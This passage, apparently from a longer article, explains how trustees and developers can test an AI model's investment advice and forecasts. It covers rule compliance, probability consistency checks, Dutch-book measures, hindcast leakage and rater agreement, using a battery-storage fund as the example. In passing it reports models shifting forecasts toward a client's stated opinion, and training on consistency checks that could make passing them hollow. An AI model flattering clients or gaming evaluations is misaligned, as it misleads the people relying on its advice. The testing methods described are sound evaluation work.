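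Ross and Lo write that risk tolerance carried 57 to 88% of the weight across most models. For shares and bonds, however, their detailed results show only GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Nano in that range, with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini at 39 to 55%. Making the models search the web first cut GPT-4o's concentration by 65% for cash but raised it by 16% for shares. It also made the GPT-5.4 models' portfolios more alike from one client to the next.

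A high concentration isn't always a fault. In the simplest textbook model, an investor with no wages to consider should put this fraction of their wealth into shares:

(*μ* − *r*) / (*γσ*²).

Here *μ* − *r* is the expected return above that of a safe asset, *σ*² is the variance of the return and *γ* is the investor's aversion to risk. The formula doesn't include age or income, so an adviser who followed it would score 1. Ross and Lo reply that suitability rules also require advisers to consider how large a loss the client can afford. That is a strong reply for real households, because someone willing to take risks may have no savings.

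Bad advice can also have a low concentration. For example, an assistant that gave marital status as much weight as cash needs would score well. The method identifies the details that change the recommendation, but someone still has to judge whether they move it in the right direction and far enough.

A developer could run the same test with several hundred invented endowments that differ in spare cash, yearly spending, existing energy investments and the trustees' stated appetite for risk. If the recommended commitment changes with the trustees' appetite for risk but not with a shortage of cash, the advice is unsuitable even if the storage forecast is excellent.

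A program can check written limits directly. *BiasMix-Finance* (Kukreja, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) asked three models for portfolios that respected limits on risk, fees and concentration, using prompts that pushed towards fashionable investments such as small companies. Depending on the model and the prompting method, 48 to 86% of the first drafts broke at least one limit. The limits for cautious investors were so tight that every draft for them failed, which raised the overall failure rates above what ordinary advice would produce. A second program then replaced each faulty portfolio with the nearest one within the limits. If the endowment's policy caps any single fund at 10%, the endowment can reject a 15% commitment without forecasting the fund's returns.

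### Do the probabilities fit together?

Probabilities have to obey certain rules however events turn out. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used four of these rules to test GPT-4 on questions nobody could answer yet, some about events as late as 2050. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if its score exceeded 0.2.

| Rule | Example | Strong violations |
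|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 100% | Women will, or will not, hold over half the US Senate in 2035 | 10.9% |
| Rewording doesn't change the answer | Two versions of a question about banana exports | 12.5% |
| Running totals never fall | The number of people who have climbed Everest by 2028, 2032 and 2036 | 16.0% |
| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | Two related events before 2050 | 58.8% |

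Chance variation between runs explained less than a fifth of the strong violations. Telling GPT-4 to also consider the opposite question cut its negation failures to 2.9%, but its failures rose to 17.3% on reworded questions and to 68.6% on the last rule. A model can therefore improve on one rule without becoming more consistent in general.

Consistency is most useful to the endowment if consistent forecasters also tend to be accurate. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested forecasters built on eight models against ten consistency rules, then compared the results with the forecasters' Brier scores on resolved questions. With the rules combined, the correlation between inconsistency and error ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and the scoring method.

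The best single rule was the conditional rule, which requires the chance of A multiplied by the chance of B given A to equal the chance of both. Its correlations ranged from 0.69 to 0.92. The negation rule had a correlation of at least 0.60 on one set of questions and a negative correlation on the other. It is easy to pass, because a forecaster who answers 50% to everything never breaks it. The same forecaster fails the conditional rule, since 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%.

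Part of the correlation between consistency and accuracy probably arises because stronger models are better at both. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to obey particular rules, they became more consistent on those rules but not reliably more accurate. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes several studies in which training improved coherence. If developers start training models on these checks, passing them will become weaker evidence of accuracy. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, so researchers can eventually see whether the correlation holds over a few years.

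*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) combines all the rules for a set of events into one number, the largest profit a bettor could guarantee if the model's probabilities were prices, as with the trustee's two tickets earlier. In one case, a model forecast a share's return for the next day, measured in standard deviations. It gave a 40.00% chance to a return between −1 and 0, 38.33% to one between 0 and 1, and 81.67% to one between −1 and 1. The first two probabilities should add up to the third, but they fall 3.34 percentage points short. A bettor who buys a third of a unit of the bet on each narrow range and sells a third of a unit of the bet on the wide range makes 0.0111 per unit staked, whatever the share does.

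Across 15 models, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 to 0.199, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The two measures ranked the models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Differences in profit were clear for 101 of the 105 pairs of models, and differences in Brier score for 32. Some models may have seen the share prices in training, which could have improved their accuracy. Irrelevant details in the prompt could raise the guaranteed profit tenfold, so an assistant may look more coherent in a test without such details than it is in a real conversation with a trustee.

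The tester should ask the related questions in separate chats. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) did this with three models, and for nearly every model and rule, the answers were inconsistent more than half the time. When the questions came in one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10% of scenarios, and Gemma 4 broke them in one of 30. A model that can see its earlier answers can make the next one match. This may help explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which compared outcomes within the same event, found excellent consistency in most models.

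Forecasts can also satisfy every rule and still be absurd together. *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, from the forecasting company FutureSearch, gives the example of an AI that puts an 8% chance on Russia invading a European country other than Ukraine and 7% on it invading Austria. These numbers imply that if Russia invades another European country, it will almost certainly be Austria. In the endowment's case, an assistant might give a 40% chance that the fund beats the index and a 38% chance that it beats it by ten points a year. That would mean that if the fund beats the index at all, it will almost certainly do so by that much.

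FutureSearch had a model look for such problems in nine AI forecasters' answers and correct them. The forecasters that needed smaller corrections were generally more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The corrections improved all nine average scores, and four of the improvements were statistically significant. However, the reviewing model used its own judgment about the world, so the size of its corrections may partly measure how far each forecaster disagreed with the reviewer, rather than how much the forecaster's answers contradicted each other.

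Perfectly coherent forecasts can still be nonsense. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% breaks no rule of coherence.

### Does the advice follow from the forecast?

An assistant can state a sensible probability and then recommend something that doesn't fit it. In Zheng's experiment with irrelevant pictures, the models had to work out from past dividends whether a stock was good or bad. In one example, a model saw an unpleasant picture, put an 80% chance on the stock being good and still chose the safe bond. The models would have earned significantly more by acting on their own estimates. The pictures had about an eighth as much effect on the GPT-5.4 models as on the older ones, so the problem may be shrinking.

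The endowment can test for this by changing the stakes. Suppose it has to invest now or never and would lose $40 million if storage failed. The break-even probability of success is 30% if the possible gain is $93 million and 60% if it is $27 million. An assistant that puts the chance of success at 40% should recommend investing in the first case and declining in the second, as long as the endowment can afford the loss.

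If the assistant recommends investing in both cases, it may be acting on a higher probability than the one it states, or ignoring the probability altogether. If it passes the test, the trustees know that its recommendation is connected to its forecast. The forecast could still be far too high, since an assistant that gave every fund a 90% chance and recommended them all would also pass the test.

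### Economic theory as a yardstick

Life-cycle theory gives economists a detailed standard for judging household financial decisions. It describes how people should spread their spending and investment risk over a lifetime of uncertain income. *AI Financial Advice* had GPT-5.2 advise 1,000 simulated people every year from age 22 to 89, using questions written by real people. The simulation added random pay changes, job losses and market returns, and the researchers compared the results with the best choices according to the theory.

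The advice was broadly sound. More than 99% of the simulated people would have owned stocks at some point, and the recommended proportion of stocks fell after age 45, as the theory suggests. The details were worse. When people lost their jobs, the model told them to cut spending by about half even if they had savings, while the theory called for hardly any cut. The model also rarely told people to rebalance after stock prices moved, perhaps because it usually discussed only new savings. About 30% of the recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%, which suggests the model was using rules of thumb. A detailed prompt from the researchers improved the spending advice but not the rebalancing advice.

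Advice that departs from the theory can still be sound. GPT-5.2 recommended fewer shares for young adults than the theory implies, but this could be reasonable for people whose pay tends to fall when the stock market does. Agreement with the theory is also weak evidence of careful reasoning, because a model can repeat a textbook.

No comparable theory determines how much an endowment should put into batteries, but theory still predicts the direction of some changes. All else equal, the recommended commitment shouldn't rise when fees go up, when the university needs more cash, or when the lock-up grows from ten years to fifteen without extra return. An assistant that recommends a larger commitment in response to one of these changes has made a clear mistake.

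### Forecasting the past

A ten-year hindcast can't fairly test a current model because, as FutureSearch points out, the model's training data already covers that decade. The old-cutoff models described earlier avoid this problem, but they aren't the assistant the endowment is using.

Shorter hindcasts also leak. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four models whether 675 late-stage cancer trials had run to completion. The public registry had replaced each trial's planned number of patients with the actual number, which revealed the outcome because it is usually low when a trial stops early. The ratio of actual to planned patients separated completed trials from stopped ones with an AUROC of 0.755, where 0.5 is random. The planned number alone did no better than chance, at 0.455.

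The models had also memorized many of the trials. Given only a trial's design, they supplied its exact registry number in 43 to 69% of cases. Choosing trials with recently published results didn't help much, because those trials were often in the models' training data before the results appeared.

With patient numbers removed, GPT-5.5 scored 0.844 on the 675 trials but only 0.647 on 136 others that the registry first listed as finished after the model's training cutoff. Memory may not explain the whole drop, because Fezzi selected the newer trials differently and they may have been harder. The lower score is still the better guide to how GPT-5.5 would do on a trial running now.

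A hindcast of storage investments would have similar leaks. A list of storage funds compiled today omits many that have closed, so a test based on it would make success look too common. Old cost figures may include later corrections. The tester should use documents as they stood on the forecast date, check whether the model recognises the case, and prefer outcomes from after its training cutoff. An assistant that does well under those conditions has real skill at forecasting a few months ahead, but the limits on longer horizons discussed earlier still apply.

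### Early signs as partial tests

The endowment can get more from a short-range forecast if the assistant says in advance how it bears on the ten-year one. The assistant's estimates should satisfy

P(success) = P(success if the price gap shrinks) × P(it shrinks) + P(success if it doesn't) × P(it doesn't).

The earlier figures for the gap between midday and evening prices give an overall chance of 18% × 44% + 56% × 56%, or about 39%. Suppose that in separate chats an assistant puts the fund's overall chance at 40%, but says 35% if the gap shrinks and 60% if it doesn't. Weighted the same way, those two figures imply an overall chance of 49%, so the trustees can find the nine-point contradiction without waiting for the outcome.

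At the end of 2028, they can also check whether the assistant then in use changes its forecast as planned. Filbry and colleagues found that models revised their probabilities badly when they answered without step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning, the newer models were almost exact on simple problems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro could handle harder ones by running code. The endowment should let its assistant reason and calculate. But the models in those experiments were given the starting probabilities and the strength of the evidence, and for the storage fund both are guesses.

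A few early signs can expose an assistant that is badly wrong, but they won't show which of two good ones is better. FutureSearch couldn't distinguish four of its leading forecasters even with 1,430 resolved questions, because their Brier scores were within 0.004 of one another.

### Scoring against other judges

Without an outcome to score against, a tester can use other people's forecasts. In reciprocal scoring, forecasters earn more the closer they come to the median forecast of a separate, skilled group. The hope is that thinking carefully about the question is the easiest way to predict what careful people will conclude.

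Scoring an assistant against the skilled group's median fails when the group is wrong. Suppose the true chance that storage succeeds is 40% and the group's median is 55%. With a squared penalty, an assistant that says 40% loses 0.0225 and one that says 55% loses nothing. If many such questions were scored by outcomes instead, the assistant that said 55% would lose 0.0225 more on average than the one that said 40%.

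Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, doesn't reward agreement with the majority. Each judge gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. An answer then earns

log(actual share / predicted share),

so it scores well if it is more common than the judges expected. If 40% of judges say the fund will fail and the average prediction was 25%, "fail" earns log(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, and "succeed" earns log(0.60/0.75), or −0.22. (Another part of the score rewards accurate predictions.) The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Under its assumptions, honest answers earn the most, but judges who share a mistake will report it honestly.

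Both methods are risky with a panel of AI models, because the models' errors are highly correlated. Copies of one model could predict each other's answers very well even if the model had no information about batteries.

Human experts provide a more independent comparison, but it is harder to interpret at long range. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) found that AI panels' estimates stayed close to those of human experts at short horizons and diverged from them at longer ones. In a study of sea-level rise from melting ice, the experts' median for 2050 in a high-warming scenario was 120 mm, while the medians from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were both about 65 mm. For 2300, the two AI medians differed by a factor of 2.6. Giving GPT-5.1 newer observations lowered its estimates further, so the older human estimates may have been too high. A large disagreement is a reason for the endowment to ask both sides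 for their reasoning, but it doesn't show which side to believe.

### Auditing the labels

To check the labels on the assistant's claims, two raters can go through the same list of claims with the labels hidden. They try to find the source of each claim and record whether it is a data series, a survey or published forecast, or neither. They should work separately so that their agreement can be measured first.

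Raters who mostly choose the commonest label will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is how often they agree and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. Suppose each rater labels 60% of claims as speculation, 25% as trend and 15% as consensus. They would agree by chance 0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15², or 44.5%, of the time. If they actually agree on 80 of 100 claims, kappa is 0.355/0.555, or 0.64. A much lower figure would mean that the definitions need work before anyone blames the assistant.

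AI raters would be cheaper, but they need checking too. When Ross and Lo had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge which of two explanations was more specific or better suited to the client, the average kappa was between 0.44 and 0.58. Agreement may be higher for tracing a source, which is a more factual task. A developer could start with human raters and use AI raters only where their judgments match the human ones.

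The most useful result is the number of claims labeled "trend" or "consensus" for which neither rater can find a source. If that number is zero, the client can trust the description of the evidence. The audit can't show that the evidence supports the forecast or that it influenced the recommendation.

### A test plan for the battery answer

The assistant's developer should run the tests that need hundreds of cases, such as those using invented endowments and recent hindcasts, and publish the results. The endowment can run the remaining tests itself.

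| When | What the endowment does | What would count against the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Compares the advice with its written limits | The advice breaks one |
| Now | Has two people trace each claim | A "trend" or "consensus" claim has no source |
| Now | Asks for the chances of success and failure in separate chats | They don't add up to about 100% |
| Now | Asks for the forecasts linked to the price gap | They imply a different chance of success |
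| Now | Changes the possible gain | The advice doesn't change where the forecast says it should |
| Now | Changes the fees, cash needs and lock-up | The commitment moves in the wrong direction |
| Now | Asks as a believer, a skeptic and a neutral client | The forecast follows the client's opinion |
| Each year | Scores forecasts of battery costs and the price gap | The assistant is confidently wrong several times |
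| End of 2028 | Supplies the new price data and asks again | The forecast doesn't change roughly as planned |

Each question about probabilities needs about 20 runs, as in the test with a believer and a skeptic. If the answers vary as much between runs as in that test, the trustees can ignore the difference from 100% when the probabilities of success and failure add up to between about 97 and 103%.

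A failed test matters most when it could change the decision. The contradictory answers in the price-gap example, 40% and 49%, are both below the 57% needed to justify investing now, so the trustees should still wait. If waiting cost so much that the threshold fell to 43%, they would have to resolve the contradiction before relying on the advice.
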